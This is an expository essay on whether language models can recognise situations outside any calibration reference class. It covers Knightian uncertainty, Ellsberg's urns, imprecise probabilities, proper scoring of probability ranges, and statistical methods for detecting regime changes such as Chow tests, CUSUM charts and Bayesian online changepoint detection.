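# Can language models recognize when a situation lies outside any reference class they could be calibrated on?

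## Reference classes, calibration and deep uncertainty

A single event can't show whether a forecast of 70% was accurate, because the forecast allows for either outcome. People instead check probabilities against a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Large language models will give a probability for almost any event a user asks about. Suppose a model gives a cargo ship a 70% chance of reaching port on schedule, which matches the record of past voyages. If a canal on the route closed last week, those voyages no longer resemble this one, but the model may still answer 70%. The question is whether it can recognize that the number has lost its basis and respond with something other than another percentage.

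Picking a reference class is hard even when nothing has changed, because the ship belongs to many classes. Perhaps 85% of all ships bound for the port arrive on schedule, but only 70% of this company's ships do, and 55% of ships that sail this route in winter. Each figure can be correct, but none is *the* probability that this voyage will arrive on schedule. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point, because there may be only two past voyages, or none, by this company's ships on this route in winter with this captain. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects frequency interpretations of probability and that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

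Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Write *p* for the stated probability and *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every *p* the forecaster uses,

P(*Y* = 1 | stated probability = *p*) = *p*.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. The reference class in this definition is the forecaster's own forecasts, grouped by probability.

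### The same number before and after a change

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 voyages a 70% chance of arriving on schedule, and 700 do. Then there is a regime change, meaning that the process generating the events changes and past frequencies no longer apply. The forecaster gives each of the next 1,000 voyages a 70% chance, and 450 arrive on schedule. Bad luck can't explain the shortfall of 250, because if the true rate were still 70%, the count would typically differ from 700 by about 14 or 15. A merchant who buys a 70-cent ticket on each voyage, which pays a dollar if the ship is on time, breaks even on the first 1,000 voyages and loses $250 on the next 1,000.

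Without the outcomes, the two lists are identical, each containing "70%" a thousand times, so any calculation gives the same result for both.

The same point holds when forecasts vary. A forecaster applies some rule *f* to the available facts about a voyage, *X*, and calibration depends on how often *Y* = 1 given those facts. A regime change can alter that frequency without changing the distribution of *X*, and therefore without changing the distribution of *f*(*X*). Suppose the port's operator quietly starts to favor another company's ships. The forecaster sees the same kinds of ship, routes and weather reports, and produces the same forecasts, while fewer ships dock on time. Only outcomes can reveal the change. If 9 of the first 20 ships arrive on schedule, the forecaster has some reason to suspect a change, since a true rate of 70% gives nine or fewer about one time in sixty. Statistical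 tests for breaks make this reasoning systematic, but here they can't be run until ships have arrived or failed to arrive.

The canal closure is a more hopeful case because it is in the news. Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which a model was trained or calibrated and the data it meets in use, and some shifts leave evidence in the input. An article about the closure, or a mention of it in the question, gives a language model a reason to set the old voyages aside before any ship is late. A fair test has to include some evidence of the change, because it makes little sense to fault a model for missing a change that left no trace.

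### Knight, Keynes and Ellsberg

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for situations in which the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group because the case is too nearly unique. His example of risk, which he borrowed, is champagne making, where a steady proportion of bottles burst and the producer treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory faces uncertainty because there are no similar cases to judge from. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" or "deep uncertainty" when no single probability is justified, either because no reference class applies or because nobody can list the outcomes.

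Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Even statistical probability, he thought, depends on a judgment that past proportions will hold in the future. And anyone can form a class by using a loose enough standard of similarity. One could count how many factory extensions in general succeed, for example, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result. He also saw that one can group cases by the person judging instead of by the situation, and check how all of that person's past judgments turned out, or perhaps those held with a given degree of confidence.

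A calibration record is a class of this sort, and it gives a model's defender a partial reply to Knight. The model may have no data on voyages around a closed canal, but its 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time across all sorts of questions, which the defender can offer as a reason to trust this one. The strength of that reply depends on how closely the new question resembles the old ones in whatever respect made the model good at them, and judging that resemblance is another reference class problem, this time about forecasting questions rather than voyages.

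On Knight's account, an estimate with no reference class is misleading because, like a probability, it is expressed as a fraction. He therefore insisted that forming an estimate and judging how good it is are separate acts.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a parallel distinction. In his sense, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He wrote of these, "We simply do not know." He argued that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had calculated the odds, and they rely on the present as a guide to the future more than past experience warrants. A model that answers 70% after the canal has closed would be doing much the same.

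Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, uses "the weight of an argument" to mean the amount of evidence a probability is based on, which the probability itself does not show. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, turned the distinction into a choice between bets on two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen color. Within either urn, most people don't care which color they bet on, but they prefer Urn II to Urn I whether the bet is on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences. Preferring Urn II for red implies P(red from II) > P(red from I), and preferring it for black implies P(black from II) > P(black from I). The two probabilities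 in each urn add up to 1, so adding the inequalities gives 1 > 1.

Ellsberg concluded that people respond to ambiguity as well as to payoffs and likelihoods. He used the term for a quality of one's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. His evidence came from informally putting the question to colleagues and others. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, stuck to the standard theory. But those who chose Urn II both times and stood by it on reflection included Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choice violates. Whether they were being reasonable is still disputed. Someone pressed for the chance of red can sensibly say 50% for either urn, so the stated probability doesn't show which urn it came from.

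### Four kinds of not knowing

With a few changes to the urns one can separate four conditions that people often run together.

- **Chance with known odds.** This is Urn II. Further inquiry before the draw won't improve on 50%, and 50% is a complete answer.
- **Missing knowledge that someone has.** An assistant filled the urn and counted the balls. Knight described two men before one urn, of whom the first knows only that it holds both colors and the second knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first man should ask the second. A language model is in his position when the question concerns a ship that docked after its training data ends.
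- **Unknown odds.** Several people add and remove balls between draws, each for reasons of their own, and the bet concerns a draw next year. There is nobody to ask, and counting today's balls tells the bettor little. Copper in twenty years is like this.
- **Outcomes nobody has thought of.** The hand comes out of the urn holding something that isn't a ball. Knight allowed for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Probabilities for red and black that add up to 1 leave no room for them. A forecaster can add a line for "something else", but past draws supply no frequency to write next to it.

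Deep uncertainty covers both unknown odds and outcomes no one has imagined. Ellsberg's Urn I is at most a mild example, because anyone allowed to empty the urn could count the balls. It also isn't obvious that behavior toward such an urn predicts behavior toward wars or copper prices.

Machine learning research mostly works with two labels. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process. Known odds are aleatoric and missing knowledge is epistemic, and so far the labels fit. But Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that the boundary moves with the analysis. A coin toss is chance to most people and plain ignorance to someone who could measure the coin's full physical state.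 They propose to count as epistemic whatever uncertainty an experiment can reduce. To measure it they use Shannon entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities μ₁, …, μₖ is

H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ,

and the expected drop in H is what the experiment is worth.

The method works rather well on the two urns. A 50% chance of red has an entropy of 1 bit for either urn. Counting the balls in Urn II doesn't change this, but counting those in Urn I would lower the entropy of the next draw to about 0.71 bits on average, if the bettor starts out treating all 101 possible mixtures as equally likely. So the method distinguishes between urns that have the same 50% probability, although it needs the kind of starting assumption that a follower of Knight would refuse to make.

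This definition works less well for deep uncertainty. No available experiment will tell us what copper will cost in twenty years, so by this definition much of that uncertainty isn't epistemic, even though it plainly comes from not knowing enough. The formula also sums over a list of outcomes, so an outcome missing from the list contributes nothing to the total.

### How a language model comes to express confidence

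At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. If it puts 0.7 on "yes" as the answer to a yes-or-no question, a researcher can read that figure as its confidence. A second method is to run the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree. Because differently worded answers can mean the same thing, some researchers first group the answers by meaning and then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. A third method is to ask the model to write down how sure it is, which is called stated confidence. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, most work with such measures estimates total uncertainty without separating its sources and checks the result by calibration against correct answers. They say this helps users decide whether to accept or reject an answer, but does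 little else for them.

A figure from any of these sources can be well calibrated without showing what it is based on. A token probability of 0.5 on "red" is sensible for both of Ellsberg's urns. Agreement among samples measures how consistently a model answers, and a model could answer very consistently using data from voyages that predate the canal closure. Stated confidence can convey more, because the model can write a sentence alongside the number or in place of it. But that sentence is also generated text, and it may reflect the phrasing of cautious documents in the training data more than anything about the case.

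### Recognizing, reporting and acting

"Do models know when they don't know?" is too loose a question to test. It becomes testable when one splits it into three abilities.

A model recognizes that no reference class applies if something measurable in it differs between cases with a usable class and cases without one. An experimenter could write two versions of the shipping question with the same history of voyages, mention the canal closure in only one, and compare the model's answers, the spread of its repeated answers or its internal activity. The experiment also needs a control with known odds, such as a fair coin, because a signal that rises whenever the outcome is hard to predict is tracking ordinary uncertainty.

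*Reporting* means that a reader can tell from the answer that the model has recognized the situation as outside any reference class. Lowering a forecast from 70% to 50% is not enough, since 50% is also the right answer for a fair coin. The model would have to write that the past rate no longer applies, give a wide range and the reason for it, or decline to give a number and explain why. It would also have to leave these things out when the old rate still holds, because a caveat attached to every forecast wouldn't help the reader tell the two cases apart.

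*Acting* on it means that the model changes its choices by looking for more information, committing less money, or passing the decision to a person. Success is harder to define here. Knight thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a decision taken in isolation, and he expected the man who doesn't know the mix of balls to bet as if the chances were even. Many of the people Ellsberg describes acted more conservatively, as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which change in behavior counts as success, and include cases where the old rate still holds so that a model can't pass by refusing every bet.

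A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might have an internal signal that doesn't affect its answer, or produce a fluent warning out of habit without any such signal. It might also write, correctly, that the old arrival rates are uninformative now that the canal has closed, and then offer 70 cents for the merchant's dollar ticket in the next task.

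## Whether deep uncertainty differs from a probability

Suppose a canal has closed, and a merchant insists that no probability applies to the next voyage. A dealer offers the merchant a ticket that pays a dollar if the ship arrives on schedule, and the merchant would pay at most 40 cents for it. Subjectivists about probability would say that the merchant does assign a probability to the ship arriving on schedule, of about 40%.

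The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. De Finetti also showed that prices are safe from a guaranteed loss only if they obey the laws of probability. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) give the example of a bookmaker who prices an event at 60 cents and its opposite at 70. An opponent can make the bookmaker buy both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one of them pays a dollar, so the bookmaker loses 30 cents whatever happens.

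Savage reached a similar conclusion from choices alone, proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, writing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event" (quoted in Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025, *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*).

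On this view, the merchant must either buy the ticket or leave it, and either choice implies something about the odds. A merchant who claims to have "no probability" then either has a wide prior, a distribution spread over many possible on-time rates, or is evading the question, since the unstated number can be inferred from the merchant's purchases.

### Past breaks as a reference class

A subjectivist can go further and argue that the canal closure does have a reference class. Canals have closed before, dockers have gone on strike, and wars have shut sea lanes. Suppose the merchant has records of ten such disruptions. Before each one, 70% of ships arrived on schedule. Afterwards the rates were 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65 and 70%, which average 55%. A forecaster who says 55% for the first voyage after every disruption will be calibrated across disruptions if future disruptions resemble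 past ones. The spread of the ten rates also determines how much the forecaster should revise the forecast after each voyage. If the first ship is late, the forecast for the second falls to 53%.

The economists Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann developed a Bayesian method of this kind for economic time series. Each new regime's parameters come from a distribution that the forecaster estimates from earlier regimes, and the forecast allows for further breaks before the date being forecast.

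This argument is strong because many changes that people call unprecedented resemble earlier ones, and a regime change isn't deep uncertainty if similar changes have happened often enough. But the argument doesn't solve the reference class problem, because someone still has to judge that a canal closure belongs with dock strikes. Ten disruptions also support an estimate far less well than a thousand voyages do. Finally, the method assumes that the break changes a rate but not the set of possible outcomes. If the shipping line responds to the closure by abolishing its schedule, records of past shifts in the on-time rate won't help.

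### What a single number leaves out

A forecaster can give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to a coin that nobody has ever tossed. Similarly, a forecaster could give a 50% chance to drawing a red ball from either of Ellsberg's two urns.

Subjectivists have a good answer to this. They say the difference appears in how much new evidence would change the forecast. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one head raises the forecast for the untried coin from 50% to 67%, while another head for the familiar coin raises it only to about 50.5%. The forecaster's whole distribution over possible biases therefore distinguishes ignorance from a known 50%, even though its average doesn't. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this can't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin.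 Only the average matters for a single bet, and the averages are equal. Subjectivists will reply that the preference is unjustified.

A more awkward problem with the wide prior is that it can be wide in many ways. Suppose the merchant knows only that the voyage will take between 10 and 30 days. Treating all durations in that range as equally likely gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 days. Treating all the corresponding average speeds as equally likely gives 75%, even though the merchant knows no more about speed than about duration.

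Widening a distribution also does not make it cautious about every hypothesis. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity. For any probability below 1 and any frequency below 100%, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will assign at least that probability at least that often.

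A flat prior can lead to high confidence in something false. For example, a navigator might start from a flat prior and use an instrument that reports the ship's position along the coast with a typical error of 5 kilometers. Whatever the instrument reads, the navigator will assign a probability of at least 98% to the ship being more than 100 meters from a particular reef, even if the ship is sitting on it. A less accurate instrument would raise that minimum. A subjectivist can say that 98% is about right on average because ships are rarely on reefs. That may be true, but it relies on a record of how often ships are on reefs, and the flat prior was supposed to be for cases with no record.

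A prior divides probability only among hypotheses that somebody has already written down. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on this limit: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

The usual remedy is to reserve some probability, say 10%, for "something else", so nothing on the list can get more than 90%. But this catch-all predicts nothing in particular, so evidence can't change its probability. Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how probable it made the evidence. If 9 of the first 20 ships arrive on schedule, the evidence favors an on-time rate of 45% over one of 70% by roughly 15 to 1, because that result has a probability of about 18% under the first rate and about 1% under the second. "Something else" doesn't specify a probability for the result, so the rule can't be applied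 to it. The merchant could count how often past events fell outside the lists people had made for them, but that is the argument from past breaks with a vaguer reference class.

So the subjectivist has a workable answer when the odds are unknown, though the choice of prior is somewhat arbitrary. The subjectivist's answer is much weaker for outcomes that no one has thought of.

### Whether machine learning leaves it out

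Lehman and colleagues argue that the main formalisms of machine learning exclude Knightian uncertainty. Their chief example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. The agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, and the odds of each move stay fixed. The usual goal is to maximize the average of

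G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where each R is a reward and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. A catastrophe far enough in the future therefore counts for almost nothing. Researchers usually also assume that the agent will work in the same world it trained in.

A neural network trained this way produces a probability for any input, however strange. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by size and thickness, and then meets an unknown species whose measurements resemble the edible ones. The network may well classify it as edible, even though avoiding it would be sensible because the species is new.

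The claim is too strong, and Lehman and colleagues concede some of the counterexamples. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for a set of possible environments. Bounded-parameter decision processes allow for odds that are known only within limits. Open-set recognition tries to flag objects that belong to no known category. Lehman and colleagues reply that the experimenter still has to specify in advance what may vary and by how much, and that open-set recognition doesn't determine what to do about a novel object. This is a fair point about outcomes nobody has listed, but it doesn't show that the formalisms exclude unknown odds. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that keeps several hypotheses open without weighting them, though people still had to supply the hypotheses.

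Their comparison with biological evolution is also weaker support than it appears, because evolution copes with surprises by producing many different kinds of organisms, many of which die out. Zebra mussels carried from Europe in ships' ballast tanks thrived in the Great Lakes, where nothing had prepared them for the conditions, but trilobites went extinct after more than 200 million years. A model that gives one answer to one user can't spread its risk this way. The mussels also didn't have to recognize that their situation was new.

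A trained model may still be able to handle something its training formula omits. Lehman and colleagues grant that language models were probably trained on Knight's work and might handle deep uncertainty better when prompted to, but they leave this as an open empirical question.

### Ranges and worst cases

The dealer learned that the merchant would pay at most 40 cents for the ticket, but not the lowest price at which the merchant would sell one. If that price is 70 cents, there is no price at which the merchant would be equally willing to buy or sell, so the subjectivist's definition doesn't give the merchant a probability. Between 40 and 70 cents, the merchant will neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability can't consistently refuse both, because at any price they would expect at least one side of the bet to break even or better.

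An imprecise probability describes the merchant better. It replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee whose members each hold an ordinary probability. The lower probability L(*X*) is the smallest that any member gives to the event *X*, and the upper probability U(*X*) is the largest. They are related by

U(*X*) = 1 − L(not *X*).

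A coin known to be fair gets the range from 0.5 to 0.5. For complete ignorance, Martin's answer is "between 0 and 1".

That last answer never changes, which is a serious drawback. Suppose some evidence favors a hypothesis by 9 to 1. A committee member who started at 10% moves to 50%, but one who started at 0.1% moves only to about 0.9%, and others started lower still. The range still runs from 0 to 1. A committee whose members start between 10% and 90% does learn, and its range moves to between 50% and about 99%. The width of the range is also an imperfect sign of ignorance, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave it wide even when there is plenty of evidence.

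A committee whose members disagree needs a rule for choosing. Under the maximin rule, the committee finds each option's lowest expected value across its members and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

Aryal and colleagues apply this rule to a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm 1 pays out 1 with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays out 1 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both chances before every pull, perhaps to frustrate the player. The lowest expected payout is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so a player following maximin always pulls arm 2 and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 a pull. At worst, this player averages 0.3 a pull less than the better arm would pay, which happens if the true chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. A player who always pulled arm 1 could fall short by 0.5 a pull, if the chances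 are 0.3 and 0.8.

The midpoints of the ranges are 0.5 and 0.6, however, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The two approaches would differ if arm 2's range ran from 0.2 to 0.9. The Bayesian would still pick arm 2, because the midpoint would be 0.55, but maximin would switch to arm 1, because arm 2's worst case would fall below arm 1's, which is 0.3.

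Maximin can do badly when there is no adversary. In the original game, the maximin player sticks with arm 2 however often arm 1 does better, because an adversary could be setting a trap. If there is no adversary and the chances are steady at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the player gives up about 300 payouts in 1,000 pulls. Maximin can also go wrong when bets arrive one at a time. Suppose one bet on an untried coin loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the next bet, on the same toss, does the reverse. If the probability of heads is given only as a range from 0 to 1, each bet has a worst expected value of −$10, so a player who judges them separately refuses both, even though taking both would earn $5 for certain. The philosopher Adam Elga used a case like this to argue against imprecise probabilities altogether, but he later acknowledged that some decision rules for probability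 ranges forbid refusing both.

A second experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures how much reward caution gives up and how much loss it prevents. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, every pull of the 70% arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the maximin agent assigns none. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a player who knows the true world.

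| True worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Maximin | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Maximin | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 0.4 |

Maximin did far better than the Bayesian with the wrong prior and far worse than the one who correctly believed the world was safe. In safe worlds, its regret is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. A subjectivist could fairly object that the wrong prior was also very confident, when the advice had been to use a wide one. The regret figures imply that the trap is triggered about once in 100 pulls. At that rate, the better-paying arm is not worth pulling if the chance of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian who gave the two kinds of world even odds would also have avoided it.

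### Grading a range

Whichever side is right about belief, anyone who wants probability ranges from a forecaster needs a way to grade them. Single probabilities can be graded with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, which gives a forecast *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

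Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate. Suppose a grader adapts the Brier score by using the upper end of the range when the event happens and the lower end when it doesn't. A range of 40% to 70% then gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while a range of 0% to 100% gets no penalty either way.

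Penalizing wide ranges, the natural fix, can push forecasters to report narrower ranges than they believe. Seidenfeld and colleagues work through a version that adds the width of the range to the penalty. Whether or not the event happens, a forecaster who reports 25% to 75% receives a penalty of 0.5625 (0.0625 plus 0.5 for width), while one who reports 50% receives 0.25. So a forecaster whose honest range is 25% to 75% is certain to score better by reporting 50%.

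A better-designed penalty will not solve the problem. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous score that comes out as a single real number is strictly proper for ranges, meaning that the honest range is always the uniquely best report. Every report fixes two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. As a single-number forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the first penalty falls and the second rises, which traces a curve. If a range's point lies on the curve or on the side with higher penalties, some single number does at least as well in both cases, and the forecaster has no reason to report the range. If the point lies on the side with lower penalties, the range beats some single number in both cases, and a forecaster who honestly holds that number should report the range instead.

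The philosopher James Joyce holds both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that beliefs can be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

There are ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. Seidenfeld and colleagues use two scores, one to elicit the lower end of the range and one to elicit the upper end, which work if the forecaster follows maximin. Adding the scores removes the incentive to be honest, because a completely ignorant forecaster would get a penalty of 2 for honestly reporting 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for claiming 50%. The grader instead has to rank forecasts by the first score and use the second only to break ties, which gives an ordering but no total to average over many questions.

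In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give the forecaster a share of whatever the forecast's user gains. After the forecaster reports a range, the user draws at random how much weight to put on each end and acts on the result. The forecaster knows the odds of each draw but not which one will come up, so shifting either end of the range risks a worse decision. This makes an honest range the best report, but a critic could object that it does so by giving the forecaster weights to average over, when the forecaster reported a range because there seemed to be no basis for such weights. The paper leaves applications to machine learning for later work.

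Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask instead what a forecaster who privately has a range of probabilities would report under an ordinary proper score. The answer depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Under the Brier score, a maximin forecaster reports 50% whenever the range contains 50%, because the penalty for that report is 0.25 whatever happens. They also describe another proper score for which the safe report is about 58%. So a maximin forecaster with a range of 30% to 80% would report 50% under the first score and about 58% under the second, while a forecaster who knows that the chance is 50% would report 50% under both.

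### What this means for training and testing

A developer therefore can't train a model to give honest ranges just by replacing the usual score with one for ranges. The model learns to answer 0 to 100% if the penalty for width is too small, and to give ranges narrower than its information supports if the penalty is too large. Any penalty in between partly reflects the developer's own view of how wide the ranges should be. Keeping the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that learned to answer cautiously could answer 50% both for a fair coin and for a question it has no information about.

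Testing is easier because the tester can choose the cases. In a simulation, the tester knows the true rates and can check whether the model's ranges contain them and whether the ranges stay narrow when the old rate still holds. The tester can also look for differences in behavior that the subjectivist's arguments did not rule out, such as how far the model's forecast moves after one more piece of evidence and whether there is a gap between its buying and selling prices for a ticket.

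The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a reference class. If the canal closes and a model answers 55% based on ten earlier disruptions, it has not made a mistake. A different kind of answer is warranted only if the test question involves a change with no such record.

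## What statistical tests can detect when a regime changes

A regime change appears in data as a structural break, meaning a shift in the parameters of a time series or regression. Statisticians have developed tests for such breaks since the 1950s. How early these tests can detect a break is a useful standard for judging a language model.

### Looking back for a break

The simplest case is a break at a known date. Suppose the merchant knows when the canal closed and has the durations of ten voyages from before the closure and ten from after it. The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for this case in 1960. The analyst fits one regression to all the data, then a separate regression to each period, and compares the errors. Separate regressions never fit worse, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. If *S* is a sum of squared errors, *k* the number of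 coefficients in each regression and *n* the number of observations, the test statistic is

F = [(*S*(all) − *S*(before) − *S*(after)) / *k*] / [(*S*(before) + *S*(after)) / (*n* − 2*k*)].

In the simplest regression, the prediction is the average, so *k* = 1. Suppose the voyages averaged 20 days before the closure and 23 days after it, and the squared errors around those averages add up to 81 in each period. Around the overall average of 21.5 days, they add up to 207. F is then 45 / (162 / 18) = 5. If nothing had changed, an F of at least 5 would turn up about 4% of the time, so the merchant has fairly good evidence of a break.

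The 4% figure is right only if the merchant chose the date without looking at the durations. Someone who tries every date and reports the largest F will find false breaks in steady data much more often. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates, with critical values that allow for the search. For a given number of breaks, it picks the dates that minimize the total squared error. There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks among 100 observations, but only 5,050 stretches of consecutive observations, so a computer can calculate the error for each stretch once and use those results to find the best combination. An extra break never makes the fit worse, so the analyst tests whether each one reduces the error by more than chance would. The analyst also has to set a minimum length for each stretch, so the method can't find a break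 in the last few observations.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

A merchant who wants a warning while ships are still coming in could use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let *z*ₙ be the number of standard deviations by which observation *n* exceeds the old average. The chart keeps a running total,

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*),

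and gives an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*. A second total does the same for falls. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the two adjustments. A plain sum of deviations wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance *k*, which is usually half the shift one wants to catch, pulls the total back down, and resetting it at zero throws away old evidence that all was well.

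An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through fifteen simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. Their true average is 50 for the first seven and about 56.5 afterwards, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the total climbs like this:

| Observation | *z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the shift) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
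| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the fifth observation after the shift. The chart is worse at dating the change than at detecting it. The usual estimate of the change point is the observation after the total was last zero, which here is observation 2, six observations too early.

The average delay is easy to estimate for a shift of exactly one standard deviation. Each new observation adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total on average, so it takes about ten to go from 0 to 5. Tables from SAS, a statistics software company, put the average at 10.4. When nothing has changed, a chart that watches for both rises and falls gives a false alarm once every 465 observations on average, and a chart that watches in one direction only gives one every 931. The merchant can have fewer false alarms by raising the threshold,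 but will then wait longer for a true one:

| Threshold | Observations per false alarm | Delay, shift of 0.5 SD | Delay, shift of 1 SD | Delay, shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

A better chart wouldn't remove the delay. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that, among all charts with the same false-alarm rate, the CUSUM has the shortest average delay for the shift it is tuned to. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the analyst knows their distribution before and after the change. In real series, observations often depend on earlier ones. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 when each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

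The chart also works when each ship is recorded only as on time or late. Each outcome then adds the logarithm of its probability under the new regime divided by its probability under the old one. If the merchant fears a fall in the on-time rate from 70% to 45%, a late ship adds log(0.55/0.30), or 0.61, and a punctual ship subtracts 0.44. With a threshold of 3, the alarm can't go off until at least five ships have been late.

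### Estimating how long the current regime has lasted

A CUSUM gives an alarm or no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible "run length", the number of observations since the last break. Their algorithm repeats a few steps:

1. For each possible run length, predict the next observation using only the data from that run.
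2. When the observation arrives, multiply the probability of each run length by the probability its prediction gave to what happened.
3. Move a fixed share of the total, called the hazard, to a run length of zero, and let every other run grow by one. If breaks come every 250 observations on average, the hazard is 1/250.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The forecast is the average of all the runs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

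Suppose 70 of the last 100 ships arrived on time and the merchant is sure that all 100 belong to one regime. The merchant gives each voyage a 2% chance of starting a new regime, in which any on-time rate is equally likely. If the next ship is late, the probability that the old regime has ended is about 3%. It rises to 22% after three late ships in a row and 64% after five. By then, the forecast probability that the next ship arrives on time has dropped from 69% to about 35%.

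This comes closer than the other methods to expressing that an old record no longer applies. Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average jumps from one layer of rock to the next. Its predictions became less certain immediately after each jump because the new run contained so little data. But the merchant had to supply both the 2% and the range of rates that a new regime might have. Both are judgments about regimes in general, so the method relies on past breaks as a reference class.

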